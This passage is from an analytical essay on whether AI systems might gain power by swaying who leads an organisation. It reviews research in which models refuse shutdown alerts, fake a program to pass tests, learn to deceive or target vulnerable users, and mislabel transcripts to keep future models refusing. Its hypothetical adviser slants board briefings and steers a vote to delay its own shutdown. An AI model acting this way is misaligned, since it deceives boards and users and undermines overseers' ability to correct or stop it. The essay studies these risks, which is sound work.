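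*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how seven models behaved when they controlled a computer. It defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needed. Each model administered a simulated Linux machine and received ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. If asked to restrict remote logins, for example, a model could do only that, or it could also add its own key so that it could always get back in.

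The researchers ran each model ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In the first condition, they added nothing to the instructions. In the second, they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In the third, they warned it that they would review its work for shortcuts, and in the fourth they gave both warnings. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or about 1.4% of all tasks.

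After correction for the judge's errors, the rates were 0% for Grok 4 Fast, 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 0.28% and 1.54% for the other five models. Gemini's rate may partly reflect confusion. It could see the names of later tasks and sometimes guessed what they involved and started them before anyone had assigned them.

If models sought power in order to survive, one would expect threats of termination to make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged it in 7 of 700 tasks when there was only a threat and 14 of 700 when there was no warning, although these numbers are too small to show that threats reduce it. Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer.

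To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and ignore termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. Those were obvious cases, so the check does not show that the judge would catch subtle ones. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it may have failed to recognise some problems in its own behaviour.

The power-seeking rates exclude refusals to abandon a task, which were much more common and which Azarm and colleagues counted separately as resistance to changes of goal. The researchers sometimes sent a security alert, with the correct code, that told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Claude reasoned that the alert had arrived as a message from a user and was probably an attack. These refusals may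 reflect misplaced caution about security rather than power-seeking, but they would still matter to a board that relied on being able to stop the system.

The tests also weaken Thorstad's reassurance about language models, because a model can understand what people want and still do something else. When GPT-5 Mini could not build a database program, it wrote a fake one that returned the answers needed to pass the program's tests.

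The low rates are mildly reassuring about the third premise. The models rarely tried to gain extra power in ordinary technical work, even though Azarm and colleagues had chosen tasks where extra power would have offered some advantage. But the tests lasted at most 250 turns, all seven models now have newer successors, and the simulated machine had no leaders to replace. A closer test would give a model the adviser's job and tell it in some runs that the operations chief would widen its role, and in others that the operations chief would leave its role unchanged. Harsher briefings on the chief executive in the first case would be evidence of the motive.

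### Whether people lose power when a system gains it

Even a system that seeks and gains a wider role need not take power from anyone. Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people, and argues that instrumental convergence is mainly about the first. One party can often gain that kind of power without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more as well. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anything one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings.

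Bales describes three ways people might lose power to AI systems. In domination, the systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Severe incapacitation and disenfranchisement are most plausible if systems have goals that stretch far into the future and always benefit from more resources. A system with such a goal would also have a stronger motive to care who leads the company next year than one that only tries to write its next briefing well.

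Power over people also has to be worth having. Bales points out that a very weak system could not get it, while a very strong one might not need human labour or fear human interference. A system between those extremes might do better by trading with people than by using force, because people who are attacked may fight back, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

The freight company's directors might compare the two candidates openly, choose the operations chief and vote to let the system approve spending. The system would have gained power, but the directors would keep theirs, because they could withdraw the permission at the next meeting. If the system had instead secured the operations chief's appointment by slanting its briefings, it would have exercised power over the directors without their agreement. They would have lost some say over who runs the company, even if the new chief executive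 then gave the system nothing.

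## Whether replacing a leader brings the change intended

An adviser that slants its briefings to favor a successor takes a risk for no return if that successor gives it nothing. The third premise therefore requires, besides a motive, that someone be able to replace the leader and that the new leader stay in office long enough to do what the instigator wanted.

### How few people decide

Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. On the freight company's board, the selectorate is nine people and the winning coalition is five. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes, so he is a winning coalition of one.

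A small selectorate makes leadership a cheap point of influence because each vote is more likely to decide the result. Suppose each director is equally likely to vote for or against removing the chief executive, whatever the others do. If an adviser then wins over one director for certain, the chance of removal rises from 50% to

(1 + 70/256) / 2 ≈ 64%,

where 70/256 is the chance that the other eight split evenly. The same calculation for larger groups gives much smaller effects.

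| Who votes | Number of voters | Chance that the others split evenly | Chance of removal with one vote secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | 9 | 27% | 64% |
| Party caucus | 201 | 5.6% | 53% |
| National electorate | 30,000,001 | 0.015% | 50.007% |

Electorates are rarely this evenly balanced, and a single vote matters far less when voters lean even slightly to one side. Votes within a party caucus can be very close. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher beat Michael Heseltine by 204 votes to 152 among Conservative members of parliament, but her lead was four votes short of what the rules required. If two of Heseltine's supporters had switched to her, she would have avoided a second ballot. She announced her resignation two days later.

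An AI system can talk to millions of voters at once, which makes a large electorate easier to influence than it used to be. But journalists and opponents are more likely to notice a message sent to millions of people than a paragraph included in nine briefings.

A small group can be hard to turn against its leader. According to selectorate theory, a challenger can promise the leader's supporters more than they get now, but may drop them after taking office. If the challenger picks a new coalition at random, a defector's chance of being in it is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. For an autocrat who needs the support of 20 of 1,000 eligible officers, that chance is 2%, so the supporters have good reason to stay loyal. For the freight company's directors, it is 5/9, or 56%, and directors who get nothing from the chief executive personally have even less to lose.

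The theory also gives a reason to expect little change from a new leader. It holds that leaders choose policies mainly to keep their coalition's support, and a successor who needs the support of the same five directors will face much the same pressures. If most of the board dislikes letting an AI system approve spending, the operations chief may drop the idea once she has the job.

### Evidence that leaders matter

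A leader's effect is hard to measure because countries and companies often replace leaders when things are already going badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. Economic conditions had not determined when these leaders left. Jones and Olken compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after.

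If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than at other times. In fact the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better is

6 × √(0.31 / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth per year.

This estimate assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger than estimated. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the analysis with the leadership transitions dated five or six years too early and found no unusual changes.

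The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. The effects were strongest where autocrats had no political parties or legislature to restrain them. A chief executive who answers to a board, lenders and customers is more like the democratic leaders, so replacing her might change less than replacing an autocrat would.

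These results are also discouraging for anyone who wants a particular change. The average effect of a leader's death on growth was almost exactly zero because improvements and declines roughly cancelled out, and neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's own contribution to growth. They found few statistically significant contributions and concluded that it is difficult to know which leaders are good for growth.

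*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) examines how the results of 12,753 Danish firms changed when their chief executives were in hospital, using data from 1996 to 2012. Because it compares the same firm under the same chief executive, the study avoids the problem that good executives may choose good firms. The absences had significant effects on profitability and investment, especially in growing firms, family-controlled firms and those with younger chief executives. Absences of other senior executives had no similar effect. This shows that a chief executive's work matters, but not what replacing one would do, since an absence leaves a gap that a replacement would fill. The firms were also small or medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, and one person may matter less in a large company.

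Investors seem to have some idea of whether a company would do better under a new chief executive. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) found in *Good and Bad CEOs* that the deaths of old chief executives tend to raise a company's value, and that the market's reaction to a death predicts how the company's operating performance will change. An AI system that forecasts as well as investors might therefore be able to pick a successor who would raise profits. This ability would be less useful to a system trying to expand its own role, because share prices contain little information about how a candidate would treat the company's software.

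### Leaders imposed from abroad

Jones and Olken studied deaths whose timing was accidental, and nobody had chosen the successors to achieve a particular goal. Governments that overthrow foreign leaders choose successors to serve their own aims, but their record is poor. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) collected all the cases of regime change from the past two centuries. He found that it makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely in the target country, and does not reduce the likelihood of conflict with the intervener. Downes and O'Rourke (2016) had earlier found, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, that imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target more often than it improves them.

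Swapping one leader for another is the most common form of foreign-imposed regime change and the most likely to fail, according to Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), a favourable review of Downes's book in a magazine that opposes such interventions. Downes attributes this to the new leader having to answer to both the foreign government that installed him and the people he governs. His own people may overthrow him if he serves the foreign government, but if he serves them, he disappoints the government that installed him to serve its interests. Downes also describes how defeated armies break up and their soldiers form insurgencies.

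Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay on a history website, reports that more than 40% of countries have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change. That figure exaggerates the effect, because interveners often pick weak countries, some of which would have had civil wars anyway. However, an article on E-International Relations, a website about world politics, cites a study of every war between states since 1914, which found that peace lasted significantly longer when the victor imposed a new regime. Its examples are Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945, where the victors stayed for years and helped rebuild the institutions as well as replacing the leaders.

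A boardroom is much less violent, but the operations chief could face the same conflict. If she gives control over spending to the system that helped her, the directors may turn against her. And if the system helped her secretly, she doesn't know that she owes it anything. An instigator can avoid this difficulty by finding a successor who already wants what it wants. The operations chief is such a successor, since she proposes a wider role for the system before anyone has helped her.

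### OpenAI in November 2023

People, not AI systems, caused the two corporate episodes below, but the episodes show what an AI system planning a similar change would have to foresee.

In November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. In October 2025 he testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it in a form that would disappear, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman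 would find a way to make the discussions go away.

OpenAI's board voted on 16 November to fire Sam Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors were reluctant to explain why, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned, according to Newsday.

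Sutskever forecast the vote correctly but misjudged the employees, who had no vote. He testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". If someone has a 95% chance of winning a vote to remove a leader, but the removal would have only a 20% chance of lasting, their chance of a lasting removal is 19%.

To predict the reversal, a forecaster would have needed to know how many employees would rather leave than work without Altman, and whether another company would hire them all at once. It would also have helped to know how long the directors would hold out, and whether any explanation they were willing to give would satisfy the staff. The employees' loyalty existed before the firing, so someone could have investigated it then. Microsoft's offer was harder to foresee because it was a response to the firing, although a forecaster might have guessed that an investor with billions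 of dollars at stake would do something.

Bueno de Mesquita's model might have helped a little, because Sutskever would have had to list the employees even though they had no vote. But he would presumably have given them a low salience.

Secrecy made the forecast worse. Sutskever took most of his evidence from Murati and did not speak to the other people his memo named. He testified that speaking to them had not occurred to him, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. But even an experienced board could not have asked the staff how they would react without risking that Altman would hear of it. A plan to remove a leader often depends on people the planners cannot consult until it is too late. This would be less of a problem for an AI system that already reads everyone's messages than for a human plotter, though messages written before a crisis may be a poor guide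 to what people will do in one.

### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reversed a change of chief executive in eleven days. On 12 November 2026 it announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder, had resigned as chief executive after reports about his private life that raised national security questions. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over while the board looked for a permanent successor. Days later the board insisted it was not considering Huang's return. On 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

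President Trump said he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that he sent Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials to make the case, and that he thought the fall in AI shares had helped. *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) also points to a petition with more than 180,000 signatures and the lack of an obvious successor. Nvidia's market value had fallen by more than $2.5 trillion from its peak, and its shares rose by more than 30% on the day Huang returned. These pressures acted at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

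People without a vote undid the change, as at OpenAI, but here they were a president and investors as well as employees. Some of the changes survived Huang's return. Nvidia kept the independent chair it had appointed when he resigned, continued its investigation and made a new committee of independent directors responsible for export controls and national security. Someone whose real aim was closer oversight of Nvidia would have partly achieved it.

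Both men had built their companies and had unusually devoted followings, so a reversal is less likely than these cases suggest. Madhani and Rugaber mention the heads of McDonald's, BP and Intel, who also lost their jobs over personal relationships and never returned. The freight company's chief executive is probably more like them than like Huang, unless her drivers or largest customers would leave with her.

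### When replacing a leader beats persuading one

The freight company's adviser raised the chief executive's chance of removal from 25% to 45%, which raised its own chance of getting a wider role by ten percentage points. It could gain as much by leaving her chance of removal at 25% and persuading her instead, if it opened its briefing with the cash balance and raised her chance of agreeing to the wider role from 10% to about 23%.

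Those figures ignore reversals. Suppose that 30% of removals are undone within weeks, and that a chief executive who returns never gives the system a wider role. The operations chief is then worth 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42 to the system instead of 0.60, and steering the vote gains

(0.45 − 0.25) × (0.42 − 0.10) = 0.064,

or 6.4 points. Persuading the present chief executive now only has to raise her chance of agreeing from 10% to about 19% to be equally good. Persuasion also keeps more options open. If she refuses, the system can still try to influence the vote later, whereas a chief executive who survives an attempt to remove her, and learns who was behind it, is unlikely to listen to that adviser again.

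Replacing a leader is the better choice when the current one will not change course and a few people can install a successor who already shares the instigator's goal. The successor also needs enough freedom to pursue that goal, and staff, customers and investors must be willing to accept the change. An outsider can check some of these conditions in advance, for instance by finding out whether a candidate has publicly promised to give the AI system more authority.

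An instigator who only wants to stop something needs to know much less about the successor. Suppose the chief executive has decided to switch the system off next month and most other candidates would keep it. Almost any replacement would then do, and even a removal of a few weeks might delay the shutdown. The system would not need to predict how the new leader would run the company, but it would still have to get five directors to vote for the change.

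## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

To win five votes, an adviser has to change what some directors believe or want, or make the consequences of refusing worse than they will accept. The fourth premise is that AI systems have the means to do this. The means an adviser uses determine how much say the directors keep over who runs the company.

### Kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates false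 beliefs, but an adviser can also manipulate a director without deceiving her, for instance by playing on her guilt about drivers who lost their jobs. Many conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and also shames a client about their body.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes coercion as reducing a person's acceptable options to one, which the person then rationally chooses. An AI adviser would be coercing a director if it threatened to publish her private emails unless she voted for removal. Some models have tried blackmail in tests. A system can also gain coercive power by hiding options from people who rely on it to find them. If the freight company's adviser draws up the list of possible successors, it can leave out everyone except the operations chief.

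Nudging changes how a choice is presented without forcing anyone to choose a particular option. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, though the two rates are equivalent. Robert Noggle discusses this case in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) and reports no consensus on which nudges are manipulative. Defenders of nudging argue that someone has to present the choice somehow, just as a briefing has to open with something. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door on the way to the same job interview.

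Noggle also explains why manipulation can't be limited to influence that bypasses reason altogether, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. Most people call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though these only impair a person's reasoning.

Carroll and colleagues, who are interested in manipulation that a system's designers did not intend, look at four features of a system's behaviour.

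| Feature | Question | Example at the freight company |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did influencing people in this way improve the system's reward in training? | The developer trained the adviser on directors' ratings |
| Intent | Does the system reason or plan about how the behaviour will serve an objective? | It compares how each opening would change the vote |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | The directors assume that the most important news comes first |
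| Harm | Would the person have been better off without the behaviour? | The board loses the better chief executive |

None of the four criteria is enough on its own to show that a system is manipulating people. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, or it may manipulate without an incentive because it has learned to imitate manipulative characters in novels. Intent is hard to observe, though one sign would be that the system keeps changing its behaviour in whatever way preserves its influence. Judging harm requires estimating what would otherwise have happened and deciding whether it would have been better, which the directors dispute.

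Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, influence that a person notices is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if the person objects. Guilt trips are a problem for this view. A director usually notices a guilt trip and may resent it, but she still has other options, so "coercion" seems the wrong word.

### Accurate briefings that may still manipulate

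The adviser's most promising methods involve no false statements, and they are the hardest to classify. For example, it might send an undecided director only true information about the late deliveries on the evening before the vote. Carroll and colleagues point out that true statements can mislead, as when someone tells you about recent plane crashes to keep you from flying. But every briefing leaves things out, so selecting facts doesn't by itself make a briefing manipulative.

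*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines Noggle's own definition of manipulation, which depends on what the influencer intends. One way to apply it here is to compare the briefing's emphasis with the adviser's estimates. If the adviser expects deliveries to recover by spring and leaves that out, it is trying to make the director more worried than it thinks she should be, which is manipulation even if every sentence in the briefing is true. The timing is easier to judge. If the adviser waited until the evening so that she couldn't ask about the cash balance, it impaired her reasoning.

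In a second case, the adviser gives two directors different but accurate forecasts. One director worries about customers and reads that the largest customer is 40% likely to leave if the chief executive stays. The other worries about lawsuits and reads that the chief executive is only 5% likely to sue if the board dismisses her. Tailoring forecasts to each director's concerns is acceptable if both directors know that the adviser does it. If they don't know, each will assume that the other has weighed the same evidence, and the adviser has deceived them if it intended them to believe this.

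According to a test by Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour only because they are unaware of it. The directors could apply this test by exchanging briefings. If neither would then change their vote, the adviser's influence did not depend on keeping them apart.

In a third case, the adviser sets out the evidence on both sides and openly recommends replacing the chief executive, but does not mention that the operations chief would let the adviser set prices. The directors know that it is trying to influence them and how. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and under their well-known definition this would not be manipulation. According to Noggle, Radim Belohrad thinks a hidden intention is enough to make influence manipulative, because people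 who don't know about the intention may not stop to consider whether to resist.

Belohrad's view fits the boardroom better. Directors would be more sceptical of a banker's advice to merge if they knew the banker would earn a fee from the merger. The operations chief doesn't need to declare her interest, because everyone knows she wants the job, but few directors would think to ask what their software stands to gain. Leaving the software's interest undisclosed would be harmless only if it had no effect on the advice, and directors who don't know about the interest can't check that.

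### How often a model tries, and how often it succeeds

Researchers at Google DeepMind directly tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 participants (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated their opinion again. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which the researchers had given a covert goal. In some chats they told it to pursue the goal using manipulative techniques, and in the rest they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition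 or giving up part of a bonus payment.

The researchers measured how often the model attempted manipulation (propensity) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). They measured propensity only in the policy chats, where another AI model checked each response for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The checking model found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

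In public policy, the model did not succeed far more often when told to use these techniques, as it should have if they were what changed people's minds. Both kinds of chat did better than the cards at strengthening people's opinions and getting them to sign petitions, with no significant difference between them. In finance, where the model was most effective, both kinds of chat made participants more likely to switch funds and to stake their own bonus. Instructions to manipulate helped there only to strengthen preferences participants already had. In health, the instructions made participants more likely to change sides, but a model that had only the covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health made it repetitive, and that the cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been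 unusually convincing.

Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting.

An auditor who counted manipulative phrases in the freight company's briefings would therefore learn little about how much they influenced the vote. The studies also don't show how much of the model's success came from manipulation. Unlike the chats, the cards were not interactive, and that alone may explain why the chats worked better. The researchers gave the model its covert goal, so the 8.8% is more relevant to an adviser that someone has secretly instructed than to one with a goal of its own.

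### Conversations that change political opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. On average across versions of the experiment, participants' agreement with a statement moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42% of the chats' effect remained a month later.

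One part of this work closely resembles the steering in the second premise. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Most of the persuasion happened without this selection, which added 2.3 points to the effect of open models (those anyone can download and modify) and an average of 0.6 points to the effect of leading companies' models.

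Personalisation helped even less, never adding more than one point, whether the model had only the person's initial opinion and reasons or also details such as age and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An adviser that has read a director's emails for two years has much more information about her than these models had about anyone, so it might gain more from tailoring.

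Providing information was the most persuasive strategy. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the claims also became less accurate. When told to focus on facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Few people could check that many claims during a short chat, and many of them were wrong, although this looks like rational persuasion.

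An experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 tested whether chatbots can change which leader voters prefer. In August and September 2024, they had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the previous two elections. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, Science in Poland reports. About a third of the shift remained more than a month later, according to *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025). The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where about 1,500 and 2,100 people took part, according to Scientific American.

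The American shifts were smaller than the average shift on policy issues, perhaps because most people already had firm opinions about both candidates. Directors, who know their chief executive well, may also have firm opinions. But the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The freight company's directors don't expect this from their adviser, so they may be less guarded.

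*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a further series of experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The experiments included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues, research them in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. They also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and raised more than three times as much as canvassers did for a charity that the canvassers' firm had worked for.

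The AI systems' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, their lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

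The AI systems' effect faded, but no faster than that of human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If a flood of claims worked by leaving people no time to think of objections, one would expect the AI systems' effect to have faded faster than the human persuaders'.

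A change of opinion does not always lead to an action such as a board vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Of the approaches the models used, giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures. A mixture of all the approaches produced the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the additional signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

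### Learning whom to influence

The models in these experiments were told to persuade, but an earlier study showed that a model can learn to manipulate without being told to, and can learn which people to target. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model acted as a therapist, and some users gave it good ratings when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving the other 98% sensible advice.

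Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In another setting, users gave bad ratings when told that a booking tool had failed, so the model learned to lie and say the booking had gone through. The researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

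The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. It does show how an adviser could come to treat one director differently even if it had no goal of replacing the chief executive. If one of the nine directors gives high ratings to briefings that criticise the chief executive, and the developer trains the adviser on those ratings, the adviser may learn to write such briefings for that director alone. Checking the other eight directors' briefings would not reveal this.

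### From paid volunteers to a board

A company's directors should be harder to influence than these participants. Directors know more about their company than most people know about a government policy. In the experiments with debaters, the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Directors also hear from each other, from auditors and from customers, whereas participants usually heard one side from one source. Directors who dismiss a good chief executive may regret it for years, while participants were paid to keep chatting and lost nothing by moving a slider.

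The AI systems' main advantage may also shrink in a boardroom. They were more persuasive than human experts because they wrote more, and a director who reads only a two-page briefing won't see that extra material. Directors also can't get answers to their objections from a briefing, which seems to matter, since the chats were more persuasive than written messages. An AI adviser that directors question between meetings would have more influence than one that only writes reports.

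An effect that shrinks to 1.9 points within months is nearly useless for changing how a country thinks about taxes, but fading gives a board less protection because the adviser only has to sway the directors until they vote. If the directors later return to their earlier views, the chief executive will already be gone, though staff or investors could force the board to reinstate her.

Months of advice could also build up an effect that one chat can't. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on them. Suppose that each conversation moves a director by 10 points and that a share *k* of the total shift survives until the next one. The shift after each conversation then levels off at

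10 / (1 − k).

If directors talk to the adviser monthly and 40% of the effect survives each month, roughly as in the British experiments, this gives about 17 points. If they talk weekly and 80% survives each week, which is also about 40% a month, it gives 50 points. A shift of 50 points is hard to believe, because the adviser would run out of new arguments and a director near the end of the scale has little room to move. But the calculation suggests that how often directors consult an adviser could matter more than how persuasive it is in one conversation.

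The calculation also leaves out trust. The persuaders and participants in the debating experiments were strangers, while a director may have relied on the adviser for a year and found it right nearly every time. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. But a long relationship also gives the director more chances to catch the adviser misleading her, and if she did, she would probably discount everything else it wrote, which is another reason for an adviser to write true but slanted briefings rather than false ones.

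How much influence the adviser needs depends on how the votes stand. Suppose three directors are certain to vote for removal, four are certain to vote against it, and two are undecided. Removal needs five votes, so both undecided directors must vote for it. If each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that both do is 25%. To raise it to 45%, as in the original example, the adviser has to raise each director's chance to about 67%, because 0.67² ≈ 0.45. If four directors were already certain to vote for removal and three against, only one of the undecided directors would have to vote for it. Raising the chance of removal from 25% to 45% would then mean raising each undecided director's chance of voting for it from about 13% to 26%.

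These shifts of 12 to 17 percentage points are smaller than the 19.7-point effect on signing petitions. Signing a petition is much easier than voting to dismiss a colleague, so the same conversation would probably have less effect on a director's vote. The adviser would probably have the most influence if the two undecided directors already doubted the chief executive, since the effect on signing was mainly among people who were already sympathetic.

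## What AI models have done in tests and in real incidents

The models in the persuasion experiments were told to persuade. The second premise concerns a system that has an ordinary job and chooses its outputs for their effects without being told to, and the fifth concerns whether anyone would notice. The best evidence on both comes from simulations in which models do office work while researchers look for misbehaviour, and from two incidents that involved real people.

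### Labels chosen for their effects

In the clearest of these tests, language models only had to label transcripts "compliant" or "non-compliant", depending on whether another AI model had followed its operator's instructions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reported the test in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, on a research blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In all 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The operator wanted help with experiments meant to distress AI models in ten transcripts, and with a system for watching citizens in the other eight. The correct label was therefore always "non-compliant", even if the refusal was admirable.

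Developers use labels like these to train new models. One version of the prompt told the judging model that its developer would use "non-compliant" transcripts as examples of what future models should not do, which would train the refusals away. A second version told it that the developer would use the "compliant" transcripts as bad examples instead. A third left out how the developer would use the labels. The table shows the share of labels that two Claude models got wrong, with 90 calls for each figure.

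| What the prompt said about the labels | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" transcripts become bad examples | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Nothing about their use | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| "Compliant" transcripts become bad examples | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The most natural explanation for these results is that the models often chose a label for its effect, which is steering. The transcripts were the same in every row, so a model that only reported what it had read would have made about as many mistakes in each. A model that was confused by the mention of training would have done badly in both the first and last rows. In one case Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant", noted that this label would teach future models not to refuse, and answered "compliant".

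The prompt told the models what each label would lead to, whereas the freight company's adviser would have to predict for itself how a briefing would change the vote. The experiment therefore tests the second premise separately from the first, and shows that some models steer when they know what their answer will lead to.

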